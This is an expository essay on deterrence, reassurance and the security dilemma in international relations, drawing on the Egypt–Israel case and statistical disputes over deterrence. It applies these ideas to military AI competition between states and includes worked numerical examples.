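# Deterrence and reassurance in preventing military AI arms races between states

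## Deterrence, reassurance and the rival's motive

Deterrence and reassurance are two ways for a state to keep a rival from arming against it or attacking it. A state that deters threatens to defeat an attack or punish it. A state that reassures tries to lower the rival's fear by showing that it does not intend to attack or exploit the rival. Political scientists developed both ideas for armies, fleets and nuclear missiles, and people now apply them to military AI, the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. Measures that serve one aim can undermine the other. A new weapon that makes a threat believable may also frighten a state with no plans to attack. Concessions can calm a frightened state, but they may tempt an ambitious one. The right mix therefore depends largely on why the rival is arming, which is hard to find out.

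### Threats and the promises inside them

Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, describes a government's choice between attacking and holding back in terms of expected value. The expected value of each option is the sum of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counted as its benefits minus its costs, multiplied by its probability. Deterrence succeeds when the expected value of attacking drops below that of holding back. Deterrence by denial reduces what the attacker can expect to gain, as when air defences make it unlikely that bombers will get through. Deterrence by punishment leaves the possible gains unchanged but threatens losses, such as retaliation against the attacker's cities. In both cases, the rival discounts the threat according to how likely it thinks the deterring state is to carry it out, so a threat has to be credible as well as large.

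Deterrence can also be general or immediate. A state practises general deterrence by keeping forces and commitments that make war look unattractive, even when it expects no particular attack. It practises immediate deterrence when a specific attack looks likely, for instance by warning a neighbour whose troops are gathering at the border.

Deterrence depends as much on what a rival expects from holding back as on what it expects from attacking, but holding back gets less attention. "Stop or I'll shoot" doesn't persuade someone who expects to be shot anyway. A threat therefore has to include a promise, called coercive assurance, that a rival who complies will escape the punishment. Under American military doctrine, commanders should likewise convince an adversary that restraint will lead to an outcome it can accept. Schaub complains that scholars have thought little about what the benefits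 of restraint would be.

Unlike coercive assurance, reassurance requires no threat. A state can reassure a rival by holding back a deployment, agreeing on rules of competition, or making an irreversible concession. To be persuasive, reassurance must be a costly signal, meaning a step that a state with worse intentions would be less willing to take. Verbal assurances alone do little because an aggressor can offer them too.

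Deterrence depends on what the rival's leaders want and fear, which may differ from what the deterring state supposes. In *Deterrence and Perception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis describes how Theodore Roosevelt, during a civil conflict in Cuba, threatened to send troops if the fighting touched American property. Both Cuban factions thought an American intervention would help them, so both began harassing Americans. A threat can also fail when the rival believes it. Japan's leaders had no doubt in 1941 that the United States would fight after Pearl Harbor, but many of them expected a limited war, followed by a settlement that left East Asia to Japan.

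### The security dilemma

States often cannot make themselves safer without making other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) traces it to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce agreements between them.

Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that German superiority at sea would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that Germany built its navy against Britain, but adds that the British tended to forget that German trade and colonies were already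 vulnerable to the British fleet.

Jervis uses Rousseau's story of the stag hunt to show how states that all want peace can still end up arming. Hunters who work together catch a stag, the outcome they all prefer. But a hunter who suspects that another will leave to chase a rabbit does better to chase one too, because the worst outcome is to keep hunting the stag alone and go hungry. Similarly, states most prefer mutual disarmament and least prefer being unarmed among armed neighbours. Unlike the hunters, governments must also worry about a rival's future leaders, because even a rival that is content today cannot bind its successors.

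Planners sometimes overlook the cooperative outcome. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. He compared three cases: Britain builds and Russia does not, Russia builds and Britain does not, or both build and the advantages cancel out. This comparison implied that Britain should build, but it left out the case in which neither side builds.

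Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends most on what a state would lose if it trusted a rival and the rival cheated. Britain after the Napoleonic Wars could watch disturbances on the Continent calmly because it would have time to stop an aggressor whose intentions had become clear. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not wait that long, so it meddled in its neighbours' affairs. Americans disagreed about a similar risk when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought one would almost certainly be a catastrophe, a belief that makes restraint hard to accept.

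A state may even start a war out of fear. In 1799 the French Directory wanted only to keep what the Revolution had gained, but it believed that it could protect the Republic only by attacking the coalition against it.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) describes two opposite ways that misjudging a rival can lead a state to war. In the spiral model, which he also names after the First World War, two states exaggerate each other's hostility although they could have settled their differences. Each relies on threats to keep the peace and takes the other's threats as proof that its fears are justified. In the deterrence model, named after the Second World War, an aggressor underestimates how willing its opponents are to fight, often because it took their offers of compromise for weakness.

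*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of notes for an MIT course on American foreign policy, describes a different sequence of moves for each model. In the spiral model, one state punishes another and expects better behaviour in return. The target, frightened or angry, widens its aims or becomes readier to use force. The punisher concludes that the punishment was too mild and increases it. In the deterrence model, the first mistake is a concession. The state that receives it believes that its own threats produced it, makes new demands, and then dismisses the other side's warnings when they are finally serious. The spiral model therefore supports conciliation and the deterrence model supports firmness, and in many situations the policy that follows from one model is a cause of war in the other.

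Neither model fits the war it comes from very well. Jervis thinks that if Britain and France had understood Hitler better, they would have fought him at a different time but would not have prevented the war, since both sides preferred fighting to making the concessions that peace required. He is less sure about 1914, and notes that historians still cannot say whether Britain judged German intentions correctly. Mounting hostility also does not prove that a spiral is at work. The United States and Japan took increasingly harsh measures against each other through the 1930s, but Jervis thinks these mostly revealed an existing conflict over China.

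Jervis argues that disputes over the two models are mostly about the rival's intentions. Later writers therefore distinguished between rivals by motive. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who studied cases in which deterrence failed, distinguished challenges driven by "need" from those driven by "opportunity". Charles Glaser calls a state that wants only safety a "security seeker" and a state that would expand even if it were safe "greedy". In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) applies these categories to China and Russia. If they are greedy, the standard advice is for the United States to build up its military advantages, show resolve and weaken them economically and politically. If they are insecure, the United States must take the security dilemma into account.

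Fear, need and security seeking fall roughly on one side of this divide, and gain, opportunity and greed on the other. The fit is imperfect partly because Lebow and Stein count a leader's troubles at home as "need", but a government that goes to war to save itself from its own public may not fear its neighbour.

Most states act from both ambition and fear. Iraq attacked Iran in 1980 partly because Iran was in disarray and partly because Iraqi leaders feared that Iran would export its revolution. German leaders in 1914, as Jervis reads them, saw war as the best way both to expand and to avoid a drastic loss of influence, so the old question of whether Germany fought for world power or to defend its position is partly a false choice.

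Scholars also disagree about whether a spiral requires a mistake. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera separates spirals caused by blunders, such as a false belief that threats make others yield, from spirals in which a state knows that its measures will frighten its neighbour but sees no other way to be safe. He prefers to reserve the name "spiral model" for the first kind. Glaser's 1997 article *The Security Dilemma Revisited* instead treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. The distinction matters in practice because governments can correct a blunder by studying how their rival sees them, but if a state cannot protect itself without endangering its neighbour, only a change in weapons, geography or agreements will help.

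The MIT notes offer some tests for choosing between the models. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because it assumes its opponents know this too and takes any concession as a sign of weakness. Firmness is riskier against a state that sincerely believes its claims are just. Concessions to a strong state are more dangerous than concessions to a weak one, because the strong state is more likely to conclude that its threats produced them. The content of the demand also matters, because gaining territory or resources that add to its power may let the state later take what it could not have taken before.

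Misjudging a rival's motive can do harm in either direction, and Schaub gives an example of each. In July 1990, the American ambassador April Glaspie did not convey to Saddam Hussein that the United States might fight for Kuwait, and Iraq invaded. Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba to deter an American attempt at regime change he expected, and provoked the crisis of 1962. Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, once said that a United States in doubt about Soviet intentions should build up its arms, since the worst that could happen was a waste of money. His reasoning ignores the risk of a spiral, in which each side arms in response to the other.

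Jervis thinks that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders believe that their own peaceful aims are obvious, and people notice a new weapon more readily than one that was never built. He advises choosing policies that will not end in disaster even if the guess about the rival is wrong, which means combining threats with reassurance. He adds that neither officials nor academics have fully worked out how to combine the two.

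### A worked example

One deployment can have opposite effects, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state fields a new weapon, which raises the chance that it will resist an attack from 0.3 to 0.6. If it resists, the attacker loses 20.

An opportunist gains 10 by attacking and 0 by waiting. Before the deployment, its attack is worth 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4, so it attacks. After the deployment, the attack is worth 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −2, so it is deterred and waits.

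A fearful state gains nothing by attacking, so its attack is worth −6 before the deployment and −12 after. But it worries that the other side will attack it later, which would be worth −40, and believes that striking now would remove the danger. Before the deployment, it puts the chance of that later attack at 0.1, so waiting is worth −4. The new weapon raises its estimate to 0.4, so waiting is then worth −16.

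| Rival | Value of attacking, before → after | Value of waiting, before → after | Choice, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | 4 → −2 | 0 → 0 | attacks → waits |
| Fearful state | −6 → −12 | −4 → −16 | waits → attacks |

The threat also affected the fearful state: attacking now looks twice as bad to it, but waiting looks even worse. After the deployment, the break-even point is an estimate of 0.3, because 0.3 × 40 = 12. If the deploying state could hold its rival's estimate at 0.25, for example by basing the weapon where it could not reach the rival's territory, waiting would be worth −10 and the fearful state would not attack.

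A state with both the opportunist's gain of 10 and the fearful state's worries is harder to restrain. It attacks before the deployment, when attacking is worth 4 and waiting −4, and after it, when attacking is worth −2 and waiting −16. Perfect reassurance without the deployment also fails, because attacking would be worth 4 and waiting 0. The state holds back only if the deployment goes ahead and it puts the probability of being attacked later below 0.05.

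Deterrence in this example also depends on coercive assurance. If the opportunist believes it has more than a one-in-ten chance of suffering the loss of 20 even if it waits, waiting is worth less than −2 and it attacks.

### When the dilemma eases

Jervis identifies two conditions that determine how severe the security dilemma is, and which combine to give four possible worlds. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land or to protect one's own. The second is whether weapons and policies that protect a state can be distinguished from those that let it attack.

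| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but states may find compatible ways to be safe |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No dilemma, though aggression is possible; others get warning of it | Safest |

The balance between attack and defence affects arms races and crises separately. Arms races depend on how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival puts into attacking forces. If defence is cheaper, a state can answer its rival's increase with a smaller one, and the build-up levels off. Crises depend on whether the side that strikes first does better with the forces it has, since that gives a state that expects war a reason to start it. Beliefs about the balance can be as dangerous as the balance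 itself. In 1914 trenches and machine guns favoured the defence, but Europe's leaders thought a quick offensive would win. Jervis writes that if they had known, they would have rushed for their own trenches. Nuclear weapons can't be stopped, but they have the effect of a strong defence because neither side gains by striking first as long as each can retaliate after any attack.

Where defensive forces look different from offensive ones, peaceful states can recognise one another. They also get a warning when a neighbour starts to buy weapons for attack, since such weapons usually take time to build and are hard to hide. They can also write treaties that make attack harder. At Washington in 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii. This left the Japanese fleet too weak to beat the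 American one far from Japan, and the United States without the fortified bases it would have needed to attack Japan.

Diplomats between the wars doubted that anyone could separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga remarked that the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive, for example, but Egypt needed them to cover its attack on Israel in 1973. Britain's foreign secretary, John Simon, answered that some weapons clearly belong on one side or the other even if the boundary is blurred, and Jervis largely agrees with him. Forts cannot advance, short-range aircraft threaten less than long-range ones, and weapons that depend on surprise are nearly always for attack.

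### Military AI and the phrase "arms race"

AI poses a problem because these clues are physical. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes military uses of AI that range from recruitment and promotion software to surveillance, early warning and battlefield systems. They include advice to commanders as well as autonomous vehicles and weapons. The report compares AI to the computer or the internal combustion engine, a general-purpose technology that may stabilize relations between states in some uses and destabilize them in others.

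Software has no range or fixed position. A program that finds tanks in satellite images can warn of an invasion or pick targets for one. An update can change what a drone does without changing anything a rival could photograph, so the warning time that Jervis counted on may become very short. Rivals can still see the drones, missiles and aircraft themselves and judge them by the old clues. CNAS adds that as military strength depends more on software, governments may find it harder to judge who is stronger and may miscalculate. It also says that AI could instead improve intelligence enough to make military power easier to see.

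Much of military AI therefore belongs in the upper row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive postures can't be told apart, but whether offense or defense has the advantage is still an open question. Chinese and American writers have suggested that AI could speed up combat beyond human control, which the Chinese writers call a battlefield "singularity" and the Americans call "hyperwar". If governments come to believe that the faster side will win, they will be under the same pressure to move first as the governments of 1914, whether or not the belief is true.

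Analysts disagree about whether the present competition is an arms race. In January 2021, CNAS called such fears overblown. Military spending on AI was still modest, and it seemed to CNAS that armed forces were adopting AI much as they had adopted computers and networks over several decades. That judgement was based on the budgets and programmes of the time, so it cannot settle whether there is an arms race in 2026.

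The case for calling military AI competition an arms race rests more on how states react to each other than on what they spend. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States would do if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster, even if they decided badly. CNAS describes armed forces that might cut short the testing of AI systems because they expect their rivals to do so, and so cause the haste they feared. It calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety and denies that it is an arms race. Someone who defines an arms race by mutual reaction could fairly call it one, but a definition based on rapid, matching growth of arsenals would require figures showing that growth.

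Calling a build-up a "race" has consequences, since a government that believes it is in a race has a reason to hurry. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser asks the more useful question of whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself and its other vital interests. Sometimes it is, and arming is then a reasonable response to a dangerous situation. In the worked example, the deployment is a good choice against the opportunist but a bad one against the fearful state, even though the weapon and its price are the same.

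## Egypt, Israel and the dispute over whether deterrent threats work

In June 1967 Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt. Egypt attacked the Israeli forces there twice over the next six years, although Israel had the stronger army. In 1977 the Egyptian president travelled to Jerusalem to offer peace. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein drew on these events, among others, to argue that deterrence often fails and sometimes provokes the attack it is meant to prevent. Other political scientists compiled a list of several dozen crises and concluded that deterrent threats succeed more often than they fail. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as a case of deterrence.

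### Why Israeli strength did not stop Egypt

Stein studied five occasions between 1969 and 1973 when Egyptian leaders seriously considered using force, and found that they thought almost entirely about their own situation. They feared that détente, the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union, would soon make an Egyptian attack impossible. They also faced a growing crisis at home, and believed they could end it only by erasing the humiliation of 1967 with a successful campaign. According to deterrence theory, they should have weighed how much Israel valued the Sinai, how hard it would fight and how much the fighting would harm Egypt.

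In 1969 President Gamal Abdel Nasser's government began the War of Attrition, a campaign of limited fighting along the Suez Canal that it hoped would wear Israel down and end with an Egyptian crossing. Egypt was unwilling to accept the loss of the Sinai but too weak to retake it. Its leaders expected Israel to fight back, but thought it very unlikely that Israel would bomb targets deep inside Egypt and try to bring Nasser down, as it then did. They also assumed, inconsistently, that Egypt would inflict heavy casualties and that Israel would not escalate to reduce them. Stein attributes these errors to wishful thinking by leaders who had no good option and persuaded themselves that the one they had chosen would work.

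Anwar Sadat, Nasser's successor, was more realistic about the opposition he would meet in 1973. He thought Egypt was the weaker side and expected a major Israeli response and serious Egyptian losses. He also believed that Israel would grow stronger the longer he waited. He replaced his commanders repeatedly until he found generals who were confident they could work around Israel's aircraft and tanks. They planned to fight in a narrow zone where Egypt could hold the advantage in defence, and hoped that outside powers would impose a cease-fire before Israel could reverse Egypt's gains.

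Israeli strength made attacking look bad to Egyptian leaders, but they thought waiting would be worse. More Israeli tanks would not have made waiting more attractive, and the prospect of them gave Sadat a reason to attack sooner. Lebow therefore considers 1973 more damaging to deterrence theory than 1969, when the outcome could still be blamed on Egyptian mistakes.

He probably overstates the contrast. In 1973 Egyptian leaders assumed that Israel would accept losing its positions on the canal's east bank, although Egypt had never accepted losing the same ground. Israeli strength also seems to have had some effect, since Egypt attempted only a limited operation. Egypt started only two wars in these years, so at least some of the five occasions ended without an attack. If its leaders were equally preoccupied with their own needs on all five, that preoccupation cannot by itself explain why they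 attacked when they did.

Egypt's leaders attacked because they wanted territory back and worried about their own public, not because they expected Israel to attack them. An Israeli planner could reasonably have seen Egypt as a state trying to gain land by force.

### The cease-fire, the Sinai and Jerusalem

The 1973 war strained an unwritten understanding between the superpowers. Each accepted that the other might intervene to save an ally from a catastrophic defeat, so the winning side's patron had to restrain its ally. The Soviet Union invoked this understanding in 1967 and again in 1973. The United States tried to deter Soviet intervention while also pressing Israel to stop and telling Moscow that it was doing so. Lebow and Stein call such understandings norms of competition and treat them as a form of reassurance. In 1973, reassurance and deterrence worked together so closely that Lebow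 finds it hard to say how much each contributed.

In 1974 Egypt and Israel entered what Lebow and Stein call a limited security regime, a set of rules and monitoring arrangements that rivals accept because they fear a surprise attack. The United States regularly gave each side intelligence about the other's military positions, so neither had to rely on its rival's word and each could expect more warning of an attack. Earlier warning reduces what a state would lose if its rival cheated, so governments can more safely wait before responding to a suspicious move.

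Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in November 1977 was a much bolder step. He first sounded out the Israelis in secret to see whether they were likely to respond well. Then he publicly announced that he was willing to address the Israeli parliament, which Lebow and Stein call an irrevocable commitment. It was believable because Sadat risked his standing with the many Egyptians who opposed an accommodation, and a leader secretly planning another war would have needed their support. By speaking directly to the Israeli public, he also built support for peace in Israel, which gave its government more room to respond and a political reason to do so.

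Seeking peace with Israel was dangerous for Sadat. He never won over much of Egypt's political and military elite, and assassins killed him in 1981. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, agreed only after President Jimmy Carter pressed him and made him promises. Under the agreement of 1978, Israel was to withdraw from the Sinai and Egypt was to recognise Israel. As the two governments carried out these commitments, they gained enough trust to deal with other questions and conclude a peace treaty. Their relations have stayed cool, but they have not fought another war.

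Lebow himself writes that the 1973 war taught leaders on both sides that fighting was counterproductive. Israeli strength may have helped convince Sadat that he could not recover the whole Sinai by force, and diplomacy then offered him another way to recover it. He also wanted Western aid, investment and technology for the Egyptian economy. It is therefore too simple to call 1973 a failure of deterrence and 1977 a success of reassurance.

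Reciprocity is a less risky form of reassurance. A state takes a small step and goes further only if its rival responds in kind. Such exchanges helped end the Cold War, as did irrevocable commitments such as Mikhail Gorbachev's withdrawal from Afghanistan. If the rival exploits a small, reversible step, the state loses little, and the rival's response may reveal something about its aims. But such a small step may not impress a government already convinced that the other side is hostile.

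### Lebow and Stein's critique of deterrence

Lebow and Stein's critique has political, psychological and practical parts. The political part concerns motives. Deterrence theory assumes a rival is hostile and predicts an attack when the rival sees an opportunity. Lebow tested this on brinkmanship crises, in which a state challenges another's commitment, expecting the other to back down. Most challengers had no good evidence of weakness. The defenders had usually defined their commitments clearly, repeated them in public, kept the means to defend them and shown they were willing to fight. The challengers went ahead because they thought only a successful challenge could save them from a danger at home or abroad, and most ended up retreating or going to war.

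A threat can add to the danger pushing a rival to act. In the summer of 1941, the United States and other Western powers froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil, hoping to moderate its policies. Japanese leaders feared that they would lose the means to continue their war in China and be at their adversaries' mercy. They decided to fight while the military balance was as good as they thought it would ever be.

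The psychological part explains why leaders may ignore even a clear warning. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann studied people who see serious risks in every option and have given up hope of finding a better one. Such people often settle on the least bad choice, exaggerate its advantages and avoid information that might unsettle them, which Janis and Mann call defensive avoidance. This pattern can spread through a government because officials learn which reports their leaders want to read. Lebow found it in Germany in 1914, in the United States before China entered the Korean War in 1950, and in India before its 1962 border war with China.

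A government trying to deter another has to know how its threat looks to the other side. In 1961 American satellites revealed how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. The Kennedy administration let Moscow know this, hoping to restrain Nikita Khrushchev over Berlin. Soviet leaders could infer that the Americans had also located the missiles and might be able to destroy them in a first strike. Lebow argues that the warning backfired because it helped prompt the Soviets to put missiles in Cuba, which offered a quick way to make up for the weakness it had exposed.

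Three Soviet officials gave some support for this in 1987, when they met former members of the Kennedy administration in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They said that Khrushchev had wanted both to protect Cuba and to correct the nuclear imbalance, though they disagreed about which mattered more. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said the Americans had thought their covert operations against Cuba were ineffective, while the Soviets had found them ominous. But the officials were recalling decisions made 25 years earlier, and none of them mentioned the speech in which the administration had first delivered its warning, so the link between that speech and the missiles remains Lebow's inference.

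Lebow and Stein conclude that deterrence has a good chance only when all of these conditions hold:

- The rival's leaders are mainly hoping for gain, not trying to avoid a loss.
- They are politically free to hold back.
- They do not badly misjudge the political and military situation.
- The defender can credibly threaten something that would hurt them.
- The defender makes its threat before they have committed themselves to a challenge.

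Sadat in 1973 met neither of the first two conditions, as Lebow and Stein see him.

Most of the cases behind this critique are failures of deterrence, as Lebow and Stein admit. They chose failures because crises and wars produce memoirs and official inquiries, whereas a success may leave no evidence except that nothing happened. They accept that this makes their explanations tentative, since leaders may have been just as desperate when deterrence worked. Lebow's argument draws on ten failures, from the Anglo-French confrontation at Fashoda in 1898 to the 1973 war, which can show how deterrence fails but cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

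### Thirty-four successes or two

To estimate how often deterrent threats work, Paul Huth and Bruce Russett identified 58 crises between 1885 and 1983 in which one state threatened another and a third state, the defender, threatened to fight on the victim's behalf. This is immediate deterrence, which political scientists call extended when the defender is protecting another country. The Egyptian attacks of 1969 and 1973 fall outside this category because Israel was defending territory it held.

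Huth and Russett counted 34 successes, almost 60 percent of their cases. Lebow and Stein reviewed most of the same crises but accepted only ten as deterrence cases, with at most two successes. Fearon (2002) points out in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that both pairs used the same definition. Both required an attacker considering military action and a third party committed to defending the target. Both counted a success if the attacker held back because the defender had persuaded it that the consequences would be unacceptable.

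Huth and Russett disagreed with Lebow and Stein about what shows that a government was contemplating an attack. Huth and Russett looked for visible behaviour, such as threatening statements and troop movements, and for signs that at least some of the potential attacker's leaders were recommending or considering force. Lebow and Stein replied that governments move troops for many reasons, and they wanted documents and other historical evidence of a serious intention to attack. They rejected the Moroccan crisis of 1911 as a case because they thought Germany never seriously considered attacking France, and an Iraqi threat to Kuwait in 1961 because it was probably a bluff. Excluding bluffs removes many of deterrence's apparent successes, because a bluffing state would not have attacked anyway.

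Huth and Russett objected that Lebow and Stein had no fixed rules for judging intentions, so knowing how a crisis ended could affect their judgement. Some of the coding supports this objection. Lebow and Stein first found two deterrence cases in the Munich crisis of 1938, one of them a short-lived success, but later recorded the whole crisis as a single failure without explaining why. Lebow also lists the 1911 crisis among his ten failures of deterrence, which makes sense only if a challenge short of an attack can count as a failure. That is a looser standard than the one he and Stein applied to Huth and Russett. Even Lebow and Stein's clearest success is doubtful, because the United States dissuaded Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964 by threatening to suspend economic aid, and Huth and Russett counted only military threats.

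Compromises also make it hard to judge whether deterrence worked. Suppose a defender threatens war but also makes its protégé give up some territory, and the attacker then withdraws. Fearon observes that the theory offers no way to tell whether deterrence succeeded, because it includes only two options, attacking and not attacking. Without the threat, the protégé might have given up much more without a fight. A threat can therefore have an important effect even on an attacker that had no immediate plan to invade.

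### Selection effects

Fearon mainly argues that believable threats can work well and still look useless in a list of crises, because states choose whether to start a crisis. Leaders who threaten in public and then back down face criticism at home, which political scientists call audience costs. A state with little will to fight will risk this only if it expects the defender to give way. When the defender looks likely to fight, such a state stays out, and most of the states that do start a crisis want their objective badly enough to accept war. The defender's threat is highly believable in these crises, but the challenger has already taken it into account.

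An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose 100 states would like to change the status quo, of which 60 would back down if a defender resisted and 40 would fight. If they all expect the defender to give way, all 100 challenge the defender. When the defender then surprises them with a threat, 60 back down and 40 attack. If instead they expect from the start that the defender will fight, the 60 never issue a challenge. Suppose ten of the other 40 also decide it isn't worth it. The remaining 30 issue a challenge and then attack.

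| | Defender expected to give way | Defender expected to fight |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 100 | 30 |
| Challengers that back down | 60 | 0 |
| Attacks | 40 | 30 |
| Success rate within crises | 60% | 0% |

Someone who studied only the crises would conclude that the firmer commitment never worked, although it led to 70 fewer challenges and ten fewer attacks. In any single crisis, a more credible threat is more likely to succeed, other things being equal. More credible threats appear to succeed less often only in comparisons between crises that began with different expectations. By discarding crises in which the threats were not very credible, Lebow and Stein kept those with the most determined challengers, so they should have expected to find few successes.

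Fearon illustrates this with German decisions in 1903 and 1914. In 1903 Germany used gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts. It had concluded from inquiries in Washington that the United States was very unlikely to resist. But the United States concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings, and Germany agreed to arbitration, though it was far from clear that President Theodore Roosevelt would have gone to war. In July 1914 German leaders supported Austria against Serbia knowing that Russia might well fight. Russia's mobilisation convinced them that Russia would fight, but did not stop them. They had thought British intervention less likely, and when a serious British warning reached Berlin on 29 July, the German chancellor twice urged Austria to show restraint, but by then it was too late.

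These comparisons make the argument plausible but do not test it across many crises. The evidence for German expectations is also thin in places. The estimate that Russia was about as likely to fight as to stay out comes from a private conversation that the chancellor's assistant recorded. Still, selection effects can explain why late threats fail even if leaders are rational. Sadat's attack in 1973 fits this explanation too, since he expected a strong Israeli response and had planned for it.

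Fearon says little about why a challenger is determined. He contrasts "opportunists", which have little will to fight, with "motivated" states, but a motivated state in his sense may be frightened or greedy. His argument therefore casts doubt on the psychological part of Lebow and Stein's critique but leaves open their question about need and opportunity.

### Reciprocity and military strength in the same crises

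In *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, Huth (1988) also used the 58 crises to find out what makes deterrence more likely to succeed. It helped if the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory, and if it answered the attacker's diplomatic and military moves in kind. Deterrence was more likely to fail if the defender had backed down or refused to compromise in earlier confrontations with the same attacker. These results favour a defender that can resist an attack but leaves its rival a way to back down without losing face.

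Signorino and Tarar, in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, re-analysed the same crises because they thought the usual statistical methods did not suit the problem. Those methods assume that a factor such as the military balance always pushes the chance of success in one direction. But an attacker's choice depends on what it expects the defender to do. In their model, the attacker compares the value of leaving things as they are with

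*p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the defender will fight, *W* is what war is worth to the attacker, and *C* is what the attacker gains if the defender gives way. Random terms represent what each government, and the researcher, cannot know about the others' preferences. An alliance may raise *p* and also go along with a change in *W*, so its overall effect need not run in one direction.

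Signorino and Tarar, unlike Huth, found that alliances, nuclear weapons, the long-term balance of power, arms transfers and trade all affect the outcome. Defenders with nuclear weapons were more likely to fight for a protégé, and attackers valued war against them less. Defenders that supplied more of a protégé's weapons were less likely to fight for it, perhaps because they sent arms as an easy substitute for a real commitment.

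Surprisingly, attackers placed a higher value on war when the victim had an alliance with the defender. This is what selection effects would produce, since only a determined state challenges a country with a committed ally. Attackers also valued war more when the defender's side had greater reserves of population and industry. Signorino and Tarar suggest that such attackers preferred to fight before their opponents could turn those reserves into armies, as some German officials did with Russia before 1914. If so, the attackers acted at least partly out of fear, and greater potential strength made the defender less safe.

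The re-analysis supports Huth on bargaining. Attackers were more content with the status quo when the defender matched their military preparations without exceeding them, and when it was firm but flexible in negotiations. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both analyses use the same crises and Huth's coding of them. If Lebow and Stein are right that most of these were not deterrence cases, both sets of results are in doubt. The model predicts more than 93 percent of outcomes correctly, but it estimates about twenty coefficients from 58 crises and is tested on those same crises. It also begins after the attacker has made its threat, so it can't measure the selection effects directly.

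### RAND's 39 cases

Mazarr, Chan and colleagues (2018) studied the question for the US Army at RAND, an American research organisation, in *What Deters and Why*. They drew 16 factors from earlier research and sorted them into three groups: how strongly the aggressor wants to attack, how clearly the defender says what it will not accept, and whether the aggressor finds the threat credible and intimidating. They then examined 39 American attempts since 1945 to protect other countries, coding five factors in each, and wrote detailed studies of Berlin, northern Europe in the Cold War, Kuwait in 1990 and Georgia in 2008. They ultimately kept 12 of the 16 factors. Excluding four ongoing cases, they counted 24 successes and 11 failures.

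They call the aggressor's motivation the first and in some ways decisive factor. Nine of the 11 failures they found involved a highly motivated aggressor, and none involved one with low motivation. But ten of the successes also involved a highly motivated aggressor, including three crises over Taiwan. Their counts, rearranged by motivation and clarity, are shown below.

| | Successes | Failures |
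|---|---|---|
| Highly motivated aggressor | 10 | 9 |
| Moderately or weakly motivated aggressor | 14 | 2 |
| United States fully clear | 19 | 0 |
| United States less than fully clear | 5 | 11 |

Deterrence thus succeeded about half the time against highly motivated aggressors and nearly nine times in ten against others. Clarity separates successes from failures even more sharply than motivation does, so Mazarr and colleagues' case for ranking motivation first depends more on earlier research and their case studies than on these counts. But clarity may not be the cause of success. The United States may speak most clearly where it has the most at stake and where rivals already expect it to fight, which is another possible selection effect.

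The study's counts are also open to the kinds of objection raised in the earlier dispute. The study treats the defence of Saudi Arabia after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 as a success against a highly motivated aggressor, but the invasion does not prove that Iraq intended to attack Saudi Arabia too. Some cases overlap, because the study counts the American posture in Cold War Europe as one case and crises within it as separate cases. The study presents its factors as a guide for assessing a situation, not as a model for predicting the outcome.

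They recommend making threats that leave the rival a way out while also easing its fears about its security. In support, they cite Huth's finding that reciprocal strategies succeeded in nearly 80 percent of cases. They also conclude that desperation over real or perceived threats seems to cause aggression more often than opportunism does. Their measure of motivation cannot establish this, because an aggressor can score high on it either by being desperate or by being reckless and ambitious. Easing a desperate aggressor's fears would help, but the same approach might encourage a reckless and ambitious one.

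Mazarr and colleagues argue that governments can sometimes know a rival's intentions. The United States had access to accurate reports before Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, China's intervention in Korea and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. American officials misread them, dismissed them or were unwilling to do what was needed to address the other side's concerns.

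## Signalling games and the problem of telling fear from opportunism

Even accurate intelligence about what a rival is building may not reveal why. A frightened government and an ambitious one can order the same missiles, and both will say they want peace. Game theorists study this problem with models in which each state knows its own motive but has to infer its rival's from what the rival does. These models help explain which actions should change an observer's mind, and by how much.

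### Two kinds of rival

A model can represent a state's motive by how it ranks four outcomes: both states arm, neither does, only it does, or only its rival does. A fearful state most prefers that neither side arms, and it arms only because it fears being unarmed against an armed rival. The hunters in Rousseau's stag hunt have the same preferences. An opportunist most prefers to arm while its rival does not, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by arming whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither armed.

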